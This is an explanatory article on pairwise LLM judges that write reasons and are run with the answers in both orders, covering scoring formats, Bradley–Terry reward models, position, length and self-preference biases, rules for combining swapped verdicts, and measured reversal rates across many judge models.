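# Pairwise LLM judges that give reasons and are run in both orders: design and limits

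## What is a judging model, and how does a score differ from a comparison?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that assesses other models' output. A developer gives it a question, one or more answers and instructions on what makes an answer good. The judge returns a score, a ranking or its choice of the best answer. In one common design, the judge compares two answers to the same question, writes its reasons and picks the better answer. The developer then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order.

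LLM judges exist because many chatbot requests have no single right answer. A short program can grade a multiple-choice test, but not a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. BLEU and ROUGE, two older automatic measures, count the words that a text shares with a reference text, but a very good blog post may share few words with the reference. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey of LLM judges, *From Generation to Judgment*, that such measures do badly on open-ended tasks.

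People can judge the blog post, but they are slow and expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, puts the price of one human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, compared with less than $0.01 for one from a model such as GPT-4o. As a rule of thumb, the textbook says that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias, because a judge that tends to favour long answers will do so however many pairs it labels.

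A judge's output has three main uses. In evaluation, it measures how good a system is. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI per unit of energy, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to decide whether the work of another model, GLM 5.2, won, tied or lost on each of 220 tasks. In data labelling, the judge labels examples for later study or training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used Anthropic's Sonnet 5 to rate how far each answer in a large dataset of pairs agreed with the user. In reinforcement learning, the judge's output serves as a reward, a number given to each answer a model writes, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind of answer that received high numbers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) took these numbers from a pairwise LLM judge on tasks where no program could check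 the answer. The judge's mistakes matter most in this third use, because the model in training learns whatever the judge rewards.

### One answer or two

A pointwise judge receives one answer at a time and scores it. A pairwise judge receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie.

An arithmetic problem from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference. Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, and the question asks for the total. Answer A gives $115 and answer B gives $295, but the correct total is $280. OpenAI's GPT-4, judging the two answers as a pair, worked out the three subtotals correctly, then added them up to $295 and declared B the winner. When it got the question without the two answers, it reached $280.

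For a pointwise judgment, the developer would send each answer in a separate request. A judge that added correctly might give answer A 1 out of 10 and answer B 2 out of 10 (scores invented for illustration). These scores show that neither answer is good, which a verdict of "B" would not. A pairwise judge that spotted both errors could only declare a tie or pick the answer closer to correct. However, a pairwise judge can see that the answers differ, $115 against $295, which is a sign that at least one is wrong. In this case the comparison did harm, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that the answers had misled GPT-4.

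The formats also differ in how many judgments they need. Pointwise scoring of six answers to one question takes six judgments, while comparing every pair takes fifteen, or thirty if each pair is run in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which trains judges for image generators, chose pointwise rewards partly for this reason. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* also tried a pairwise scheme that needs fewer judgments because it compares every answer with a single answer picked at random.

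The evidence is mixed on whether comparisons give better judgments than scores. Zheng and colleagues expected single scores to miss small differences, and to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) supports the expectation about small differences for AI-generated video. Its best pairwise judge agreed with people on 74.35% of pairs without ties, more than any pointwise (single-score) judge, though the pointwise scores were better calibrated. But on chatbot answers from 2023, the two formats did equally well with GPT-4 as judge, at 85% agreement on first-turn answers when ties were excluded. Some tasks also require a score. For example, a teacher who wants to give partial credit for one student's proof, the kind of task *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies, has no second proof to compare it with.

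### A number or written reasons

Whether the judge writes reasons is a separate choice, and all four combinations exist.

| | No written reasons | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **One answer** | A reward model returns a score | A grader explains, then rates the answer from 1 to 10 |
| **Two answers** | A judge names the winner and nothing else | A judge compares the answers, explains, then names the winner |

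A bare scalar judge returns only a number. A generative judge writes text along with its verdict or score, usually reasons, which are called its rationale. The pointwise grader of Zheng and colleagues belongs in the right-hand column because its prompt demands a short explanation before the rating. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "vanilla" judge that picks an answer without explaining, which belongs in the lower left cell. Some early judges did not write a verdict. Instead, according to Lambert, developers compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B.

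Comparisons between judges often vary both how many answers the judge sees at once and whether it writes text. *RightDiff* (2026) groups competing judges into prompted LLMs that compare two answers, scalar models that score each answer alone, and generative reward models that write a judgment first. If a prompted LLM beats a scalar model, the reason could be the second answer, the written text or a stronger underlying model.

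Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, keep the choices separate, but they use "pointwise" for any judge that gives each answer its own score, even if it reads several answers in one prompt. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, reads the answers together, and they shuffle the answers before each run so that order does not skew the scores. The Sonnet 5 labeller also read two answers together and returned two scores. Reading both answers together exposes a judge to order effects, whatever form its output takes.

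### The scalar reward model

The main kind of bare scalar judge is the scalar reward model. To build one, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. They then collect pairs of answers in which a person (or an LLM judge) has marked the better one, and adjust the model until the marked answers tend to score higher.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a positive strength *p* and sets the probability that A beats B at *p*<sub>A</sub> / (*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>). Writing each strength as *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* is the score, gives the form that reward models use:

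$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It equals 0.5 when the scores are the same and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's.

Suppose A scores 1.7 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.2, so the probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + 0.301), or about 0.77. In training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.26. If the rater chose B, it is 1.46, and the update moves the two scores closer together.

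Scores of 101.7 and 100.5 would give the same probability as 1.7 and 0.5, because only the difference counts. A score of 1.7 therefore means nothing by itself. Training only compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't make a 1.7 on one question equivalent to a 1.7 on another. A rating out of 10 against a written standard is at least meant to have a fixed meaning.

The scalar reward model is trained on comparisons but judges pointwise. It scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect its scores. A judge unaffected by order can still be inaccurate. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a different kind of scoring judge, which uses the similarity between numerical representations of texts. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 0.02% of pairs, all of them exact ties in score, but on JudgeBench it picked the correct answer 47.5% of the time, no better than chance.

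A scalar reward model also returns the same number every time it reads the same answer, so running it twice adds no information. Liu and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer generative judges, which can write several different critiques of the same answers. Adding up the 1-to-10 scores from all the critiques gives a finer scale than a single score.

### The MT-Bench judge of 2023

Pairwise LLM judges that give reasons owe much of their present form to Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, collected answers from six models and had LLM judges compare them. Their prompt tells the judge to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must first compare the answers and give a short explanation, then output A or B for the better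 answer, or C for a tie. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still reprints the prompt.

The prompt also orders the judge to ignore the position of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Orders were not enough. Zheng and colleagues described several biases:

- **Position bias** is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. On pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 reached the same result in both orders only 65% of the time, which is why Zheng and colleagues went on to judge every pair twice.
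- **Length bias**, which they called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. They padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the answers' own lists. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 fell for the padding in 91.3% of cases, GPT-4 in 8.7%.
- **Self-preference bias**, or self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to favour answers that it wrote itself. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 seemed to show it and GPT-3.5 did not, and the data were too thin to settle the matter.

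Later work suggests that self-preference is smaller than it first appeared, but still exists. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the judge's uncertainty. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it, and hiding the models' names barely helped.

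Zheng and colleagues also found that judges graded mathematics badly, as in the question about Benjamin's books. GPT-4 judged ten math questions in both orders and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 judgments. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, it accepted a wrong answer in 3 of the 20.

### What counts as a correct verdict

Most early studies judged models by how often they agreed with people. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, and found that GPT-4 agreed with them on 85% of first-turn votes, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. These figures exclude ties, and the study counted a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. The 85% therefore covers only 859 of 1,343 votes, all cases in which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders. With ties included, agreement drops to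 66% between GPT-4 and the humans and 63% among the humans.

Agreement with humans is a poor measure of a judge when people disagree among themselves. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 participants compared written arguments, and two participants agreed only 56% of the time. The LLM judge matched the majority on 72% of pairs. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a person, because a majority is more stable than any one member's choices and so easier to match. A fairer test leaves one person out and compares how closely that person and the judge each agree with the rest. The judge agreed at least as closely as the person 84.1% of the time.

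Raw agreement percentages can also make a judge look better than it is. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with the majority of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts at similar rates, 75.3% and 73.9%, but scored 0.44 and 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect). Small samples also make agreement rates imprecise. In *Joules-to-GDP*, the experts sided with the judge on 23 of 32 comparisons, which is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 84%.

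The other standard is a verifiable answer. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should look first at whether an answer follows the instructions, then at whether it is correct, and only then at style, and that crowd workers under time pressure often get this order wrong. To build JudgeBench, they had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, checked the answers against known solutions, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because one model wrote both answers, style offers few clues. In 2024 many strong judges, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing, though the test was harder for GPT-4o than for the others because it used questions that GPT-4o had answered both rightly and wrongly. The figures have since changed, and in October 2026 *CLM-as-a-Judge* reported accuracies from 61.5% to 86.8% for a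 strong commercial judge across several public benchmarks. The blog post about Hawaii has no solution to check against, so agreement with people is the only standard available.

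## How does judging in both orders work, and what does it cancel?

When a developer swaps the order of the two answers and asks again, a judge that responds only to their content will pick the same winner. If the winner changes, at least one verdict is wrong, and the developer can tell this without knowing which answer is better.

### The two calls

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used this method on summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Each request contained the article, a "Summary A" and a "Summary B". The judge had to say which summary it preferred and rate the difference from 1 (slight) to 3 (significant). One version of the prompt forced it to choose A or B, while another also allowed "Equal".

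Suppose the two summaries are X and Y. In the first call, X goes in slot A and Y in slot B. In the second call they trade places, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. The developer then translates each verdict from a slot to a summary, because "A" means X in the first call but Y in the second. The verdicts "A, then B" are two votes for X, while "A, then A" is one vote for each summary. If a bug left the texts in place, a reliable judge would give the same letter twice and seem to contradict itself. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which compared research proposals written by LLMs, therefore included an automatic check that the texts had traded places.

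The labels stay in the same positions when the answers are swapped, so the swap can't separate bias towards a position from bias towards a label, and both can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in their prompt, the share of pairs in which Claude-v1 was biased towards the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, which suggests that it had mostly favoured the name "Assistant A".

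### The possible outcomes

In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 LLMs judge each other's advice on personal conflicts. They published a full table of how they classified each pair of verdicts, and the last column below shows their labels.

| First call (X in slot A), second call (Y in slot A) | Outcome | Label in Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | X wins in both orders | Consistent |
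| B, then A | Y wins in both orders | Consistent |
| A, then A | Reversal | Biased towards first |
| B, then B | Reversal | Biased towards second |
| Equal, then Equal | Tie in both orders | Consistent |
| A in one call, Equal in the other | Tie in one order | Biased towards first |
| B in one call, Equal in the other | Tie in one order | Biased towards second |

Without a tie option, only the first four rows can occur. Zhao and colleagues ignore the strength of a preference here, so a judge that finds X much better in one order and slightly better in the other still counts as consistent.

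In a study by Zarei and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with the tie option on and the article placed before the summaries. The same summary won in both orders on 578 pairs, and the verdict reversed on 154. The judge answered "Equal" in only one order on 317 pairs and in both orders on 151. The main measures are the shares of pairs with each of these outcomes.

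- Winner coverage, the share of pairs on which one answer wins in both orders, was 48.2%.
- The reversal rate, the share on which the same slot wins twice, was 12.8%.
- Swap consistency, the share on which both orders give the same outcome, was 60.8%, counting a tie in both orders as agreement.

The consistency figure depends on how ties are counted. For the same verdicts, it would be 79.0% if every pair with a tie in either order were left out, and 87.2% if only reversals counted as disagreements. Wang, Yuan and colleagues call a pair stable only if the same answer wins in both orders, so a pair tied in both orders is unstable. Their rule would give 48.2%.

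When the correct answer is known, as in JudgeBench, a fourth measure is position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the correct answer in both orders. Suppose a judge that must choose A or B is right in both orders on 65% of pairs, wrong in both on 15%, and right in only one order on 20% (invented figures). Its ordinary accuracy is 75%, because one of the two verdicts is correct on each pair in that last group, but its position-consistent accuracy is 65%. A judge that always picks the first answer shown would have an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a position-consistent accuracy of zero.

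Swap consistency by itself is easy to achieve. A judge that always answered "Equal" would be perfectly consistent but have no winner coverage. A judge that always picked the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent, and it would have full winner coverage unless two answers had the same length.

### Turning two verdicts into one result

When the two verdicts differ, the developer needs a rule for what to record. The table shows the credit X receives under three common rules, where 1 is a win and 0 is a loss.

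| Outcome | Call it a tie | Discard the pair | Average the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X wins in both orders | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X wins once, Equal once | 0.5 | No result | 0.75 |
| Equal in both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 or no result | 0.5 |
| Reversal | 0.5 | No result | 0.5 |

When the judge picks different winners in the two orders, one option is to call the pair a tie. Zheng and colleagues followed this rule, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still used it, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The rule needs two calls per pair, and it doesn't distinguish between a judge that finds the answers equally good and one that strongly prefers whichever comes first. Both cases count as ties, which pull win rates towards 50%.

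Zheng and colleagues also described an alternative that takes half as many judge calls, which is to judge each pair once in a random order. Over many pairs, position bias averages out of the win rate. But it still affects individual verdicts, and the developer can't tell which ones it changed.

One way to handle pairs whose verdict changes with the order is to discard them. Wang, Yuan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 1,200 pairs of proposals from four models in both orders. The same proposal won both times in 950 pairs. They left the other 250 out of the ranking and reported them separately. They argue that the judge cannot resolve these comparisons and that averaging the two verdicts would hide this.

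Each discarded pair uses two judge calls and yields no result, and the rule discards the most pairs when the models are close in quality. It removed 72 of the 200 pairs between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two best models, but only 16 between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest of the four. Discarding also makes the gap between close models look wider. GPT-5.2 won 90 of its stable comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lost 38, a win rate of 70%. If the 72 unstable pairs count as ties, the win rate is 63%.

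Wang, Yuan and colleagues checked how the missing pairs could affect their ranking. It stayed the same when they scored all 250 as ties. When they assigned the pairs in the most damaging way, neighbouring models could change places. For instance, giving all 72 unstable pairs to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would turn its 38–90 defeat into a 110–90 win. However, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed above GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers also counted each pair once in their statistics. Treating the 2,400 calls as independent observations would have doubled the apparent sample size.

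With several judges, discarding inconsistent votes also changes how much each judge counts. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus was consistent on 74.6% of pairs and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B on 23.5%, so discarding would have given Claude about three times as many votes as Qwen. This may be an advantage. For a panel of small models, dropping inconsistent votes raised the share of model pairs with clearly different scores from 71% to 81%, even though it removed roughly three quarters of the data. However, Zhao and colleagues kept the inconsistent votes in their main results and scored them as ties.

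**Averaging.** Some judges return a probability that each answer is better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which tests judges that give probabilities but no explanations, takes the mean of the two orders:

$$\bar{p}_X = \frac{p_X^{\text{first}} + p_X^{\text{second}}}{2}$$

Each answer appears once in each position, so neither gains an advantage from its position. The same approach works for scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had a judge score both answers from 1 to 10 and averaged each answer's scores over the two orders.

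Averaging can also preserve the strength of a preference. An automatic benchmark in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared each model with GPT-3.5 in both orders and counted a significant win as three wins. A significant win in one order and a narrow loss in the other would count as three wins and one loss in the average, whereas the tie rule would record a draw.

The drawback of averaging is that the result doesn't show whether the two verdicts agreed. An average of 0.5 may come from two verdicts of 0.5, or from one of 0.95 and one of 0.05. Probabilities are also harder to get from a judge that writes reasons first, because the probability of its final "A" or "B" depends on the reasons it wrote in that call. To estimate its overall probability of choosing X, the developer has to run it several times and count how often it does.

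**Sending the pair to a person.** Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 80 pairs of answers three times in each order. For each pair, they computed the entropy of the six verdicts, which is zero when all six agree and rises as they split. People then judged the 16 pairs with the highest entropy. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, slightly above the average human annotator's 71.7%, and the cost rose from $6.38 to $23.10. Having one person judge all 80 pairs cost $30.

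Part of this gain was automatic, because the majority view of three annotators both defined the correct verdict and settled the 16 pairs, so all 16 counted as correct. On the other 64 pairs, GPT-4 was right about 67% of the time. If the judge makes the same mistake in every call, this rule never sends the pair to a person, so more human labour on disputed pairs would not catch the mistake.

### Repeating the calls

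A developer can also call the judge several times in each order and take the majority verdict. Repeating calls reduces the effect of chance, but repeating them in only one order doesn't reduce the judge's bias toward a position. Wang, Li and colleagues compared six calls in one order with three calls in each order, at the same price. Splitting the calls between the orders raised accuracy from 60.9% to 62.5% with GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% with ChatGPT, although on 80 pairs the GPT-4 difference is about one pair.

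Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, tried to make fewer LLM calls by repeating comparisons only where it helps. They tested three unnamed LLMs on five datasets. In one, the judge compared documents for relevance to a search query, and in the other four it compared pairs of chatbot answers. They measured accuracy against the majority verdict from 24 calls per pair, 12 in each order.

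Their stopping rule is simple:

1. Call the judge once in each order.
2. If one answer has more votes in total, stop and declare it the winner.
3. If the votes are level, call the judge again in both orders and return to step 2.
4. If the votes are still level after 12 rounds, declare a tie.

If the judge picks X in both orders in the first round, the process stops after two calls. Suppose instead that in each of the first two rounds it picks whichever comes first. The votes are tied 1–1 after the first round and 2–2 after the second. If it then picks X in both orders in the third round, X leads 4–2 and the process stops after six calls.

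Stopping on such a small lead is justified because, for nearly every pair, the judge gave the same verdict all 12 times in at least one of the orders. The exceptions made up between 0.7% and 6.3% of pairs, depending on the judge and dataset. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that verdicts are stable when the judge's preferred answer is in its preferred slot, and vary when that answer is in the other slot. Once verdicts vary in one order, the stable order will probably keep adding votes for the current leader.

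The method matched the accuracy of the 24-call majority with 81% fewer calls. Its average ranged from 3.1 to 9.4 calls per pair. A single swap with no repeats needed two calls but was less accurate.

A second version saved more calls by asking the judge how confident it was and using the answer to predict how one-sided the votes would be. This prediction set a limit on the number of rounds. The average fell to between 2.4 and 4.7 calls per pair, with slightly lower accuracy. But most of these averages seem to leave out the calls used to fit the prediction. The fitting used 24 calls on each of 10% of the pairs, so the overall average would be 4.2 even if each remaining pair took only two calls.

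### What the swap cancels

A simple mathematical model shows which errors swapping the answers' order removes and which it leaves. The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of 0.5 mean a probability of 0.62. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another are the first answer's score minus the second's.

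Let *d* be the quality difference in favour of X, *c* a content bias towards X, and *b* the pull of the first slot. The content bias might come from X's length or confident tone. It travels with X, while the pull of the slot stays where it is. The log-odds that the judge chooses X are then:

$$L_{\text{first}} = d + c + b \qquad \text{when X is first}$$

$$L_{\text{second}} = d + c - b \qquad \text{when X is second}$$

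The average of the two is *d* + *c*, so averaging removes *b* but not *c*. Half the difference between them is *b*, so a developer who knows both probabilities can also measure the effect of the slot.

Statisticians modeled order effects long before LLM judges existed. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting position bias across several judges, traces order effects in Bradley–Terry models to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. *BayesJudge* (2026) adds a separate term for how likely a tie is.

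No number of swaps can separate the quality difference *d* from the content bias *c*. If quality rises by 0.3 and content bias falls by 0.3, every probability in the model stays the same. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved this for rankings of many answers, where each answer has its own quality and a fixed feature such as length. They then fitted the model to 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. The model fitted equally well whatever content bias they assumed, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not help. They could estimate position bias, because swapping changes the order but not the answers. To separate quality from content bias, a developer needs other evidence, such as trusted labels or the same content written at two lengths.

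### A worked example

If a pair has *d* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0, X is somewhat better, but the bias toward the first slot is larger than the difference in quality. The log-odds that the judge picks X are 1.3 when X is first and −0.3 when it is second, or probabilities of 0.79 and 0.43.

A judge that always takes the more likely option will choose X when X is first and Y when Y is first. In general, such a judge reverses its verdict whenever |*b*| is greater than |*d* + *c*|. Repeating the calls would not help, because the judge would give the same two verdicts every time.

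Real judges' choices are often partly random. If the two calls are independent and the judge chooses X with the probabilities above, all four outcomes are possible. The table compares them with the outcomes for a judge that has no position bias.

| Outcome | *b* = 0.8 | *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X wins in both orders | 33.4% | 38.7% |
| Y wins in both orders | 12.3% | 14.3% |
| First slot wins twice | 45.1% | 23.5% |
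| Second slot wins twice | 9.1% | 23.5% |
| **Total disagreement** | **54%** | **47%** |

The judge without position bias still gives conflicting verdicts almost half the time, because the answers are close in quality and each verdict is partly random. Swapping one pair once is therefore not enough to distinguish position bias from chance.

In both columns, X accounts for 73% of the consistent wins, meaning those in which one answer wins twice. The odds that a consistent win goes to X are *e*<sup>2(*d* + *c*)</sup>, so position bias affects how many pairs have a consistent winner but not how often that winner is X. This is an argument for discarding reversals. The drawback is that requiring agreement magnifies a content bias along with quality. If X is better by 0.5, as before, but the judge has a content bias of 0.9 towards Y, then *d* + *c* = −0.4. Without any position bias, a single call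 would wrongly choose Y 60% of the time. Among pairs with a consistent winner, Y would win 69% of the time.

Averaging probabilities, unlike averaging log-odds, shrinks X's lead. In the original example, the average is (0.79 + 0.43) / 2 = 0.61, close to the 0.62 that a judge without position bias would give. With a much stronger position bias of *b* = 3, the probabilities would be 0.97 and 0.08, and their average would be 0.52. X would still come out ahead, as the better answer always does in this model when there is no content bias, but its lead would almost disappear.

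### Telling position bias from chance

Over many pairs, the direction of the reversals helps distinguish position bias from chance. Under chance alone, the first slot wins in both orders as often as the second slot does. In the example with *b* = 0.8, the first slot wins in both orders about five times as often as the second.

A more direct test is to repeat identical calls. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities of choosing X when it is first and second, then

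$$\text{disagreement after a swap} - \text{disagreement between identical calls} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

where the second term is the average over the two orders. In the example, identical calls disagree 41% of the time and swapped calls 54%. The extra 13 percentage points are due to position. Without position bias the two rates would be equal.

Zarei and colleagues ran each prompt three times on 50 of their articles. When the judge had to choose A or B, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts between identical runs, but reversed on 45% to 47% of pairs when the summaries changed places. Nearly all of those reversals must come from position. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts between identical runs and reversed on 21% to 26% of pairs, so chance could explain more than half of its reversals.

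This variation can remain even when the temperature, which controls a model's randomness, is set to zero. Zhao and colleagues asked each of their 20 judges to rate the same pairs ten times in the same order at temperature zero, with one sentence of the prompt reworded for half of the ratings. Only 13 judges gave the same rating every time. To keep this variation from distorting their measure of consistency, Zhao and colleagues compared each of the ten ratings in one order with each of the ten in the other and reported the share of the 100 combinations that matched.

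### Where the model breaks down

The model is safest when a developer applies it to one pair at a time, because position bias can change direction from pair to pair. Estimating a single *b* for a judge and subtracting it everywhere would save the second call but miss these changes. On one dataset of chatbot answers, one judge that Vardasbi and colleagues tested favoured the first slot on 30.3% of pairs and the second on 32.6%. An average over the dataset would suggest almost no position bias, although the judge was fully consistent on only 37.1% of pairs. The test with identical calls would still detect the bias, because squaring the difference removes its direction.

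Position bias also depends on the layout of the prompt. In Zarei and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came after them. So an estimate of *b* from one prompt may have the wrong sign for another.

Judging each pair in both orders cancels the pull of position in these cases, as long as the pull is equally strong both times. It may differ between orders, because a long answer in the first slot could distract the judge more than a short one. If the pull is 0.8 when X is first and only 0.2 when Y is first, the average of the log-odds is *d* + *c* + 0.3. The remaining 0.3 is position bias in X's favour, and it can't be separated from quality using the two verdicts alone.

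The percentages in the worked example also assume that the two calls are independent, but in some designs they are not. In one protocol, Zarei and colleagues had the judge analyze each summary separately in writing, then gave it the same two analyses in both orders. If the judge wrongly writes in an analysis that a summary contains an invented fact, that mistake can decide both verdicts and make them agree.

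## How much do verdicts still depend on the order of the answers?

When one answer is clearly better, the newest judges of 2026 seldom change their verdict after the answers are swapped. Many judges still do when the answers are closely matched, and the worst change their verdict on well over half of those pairs.

### The first measurements

In 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues showed that a developer could choose which model won a comparison by choosing the order of the answers. They had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare Vicuna-13B's answers to 80 questions with ChatGPT's own answers and with Alpaca-13B's. Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B are both small open models. The last column counts every pair whose result changed with the order, including changes to or from a tie.

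| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Result changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

When ChatGPT was the judge, Vicuna's answer lost almost every comparison with ChatGPT's when it came first and won most of them when it came second. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer. Both judges were instructed not to let the order affect them and to give their scores before their explanation, so the explanation could not influence the scores.

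When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 37 of the 80 pairs that included an answer from ChatGPT, but on only 4 of the 80 that included one from Alpaca, whose answers were much worse. This clear difference in quality helped less when ChatGPT was the judge, and it still changed its verdict on more than half of the Alpaca pairs.

### Fifteen judges and two kinds of task

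Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, extended the test to 15 judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with more than 150,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, each answer competed with one from Vicuna-13B, and the judge had to choose a winner. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, each answer competed with a human's, and the judge could also declare a tie. The study used three measures:

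- **Repetition stability** is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it receives the same prompt several times.
- **Position consistency** is the share of pairs with the same outcome in both orders, called swap consistency above.
- **Preference fairness** gives the direction of the bias on a scale from −1 to 1. Negative values mean that the judge favours the first slot and positive values the second. A judge reaches −1 or 1 only if it changes its verdict on every pair, always in the same direction.

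| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.01 | 76% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 0.23 | 84% | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 0.18 | 23% | 0.75 |

A judge's results on MT-Bench were a poor guide to its results on DevBench. Claude 3 Haiku's consistency fell from 57% on MT-Bench to 23% on DevBench, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 62% to 84%, although 13% of its DevBench judgments failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench. Part of these differences may arise because only DevBench allowed ties. The length of the questions and answers had little to do with consistency.

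Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when the answers differed more in quality. They measured this difference by how far a model's win rate against the baseline was from 50%. Part of the relationship follows from this definition, because a pair whose verdict reverses with the order counts as half a win and so pulls the win rate towards 50%. On MT-Bench, a model can reach a win rate of 90% only if the judge is consistent on at least 80% of its pairs. The contrast between ChatGPT and Alpaca as Vicuna's opponents is better evidence, because it comes from changing the opponent and doesn't depend on this definition.

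### Order or chance?

To see how much of the inconsistency was chance, Shi and colleagues sent a sample of the prompts three times each at temperature 1. GPT-4 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time on MT-Bench, so two identical calls disagreed about 6% of the time. When the answers were swapped, its verdicts disagreed on 18% of pairs, so about 12 percentage points came from position. Gemini 1.5 Flash never changed its verdict on a repeated MT-Bench prompt, but it was inconsistent on 33% of the swapped pairs.

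*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. The answers were close in quality, with both sets averaging more than 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them one at a time.

The study's flip rate is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6%, but the instability was concentrated in a few questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. A flip rate isn't directly comparable with a reversal rate. If 14% of the verdicts on a question are in the minority and none are ties, two calls chosen at random disagree about 24% of the time.

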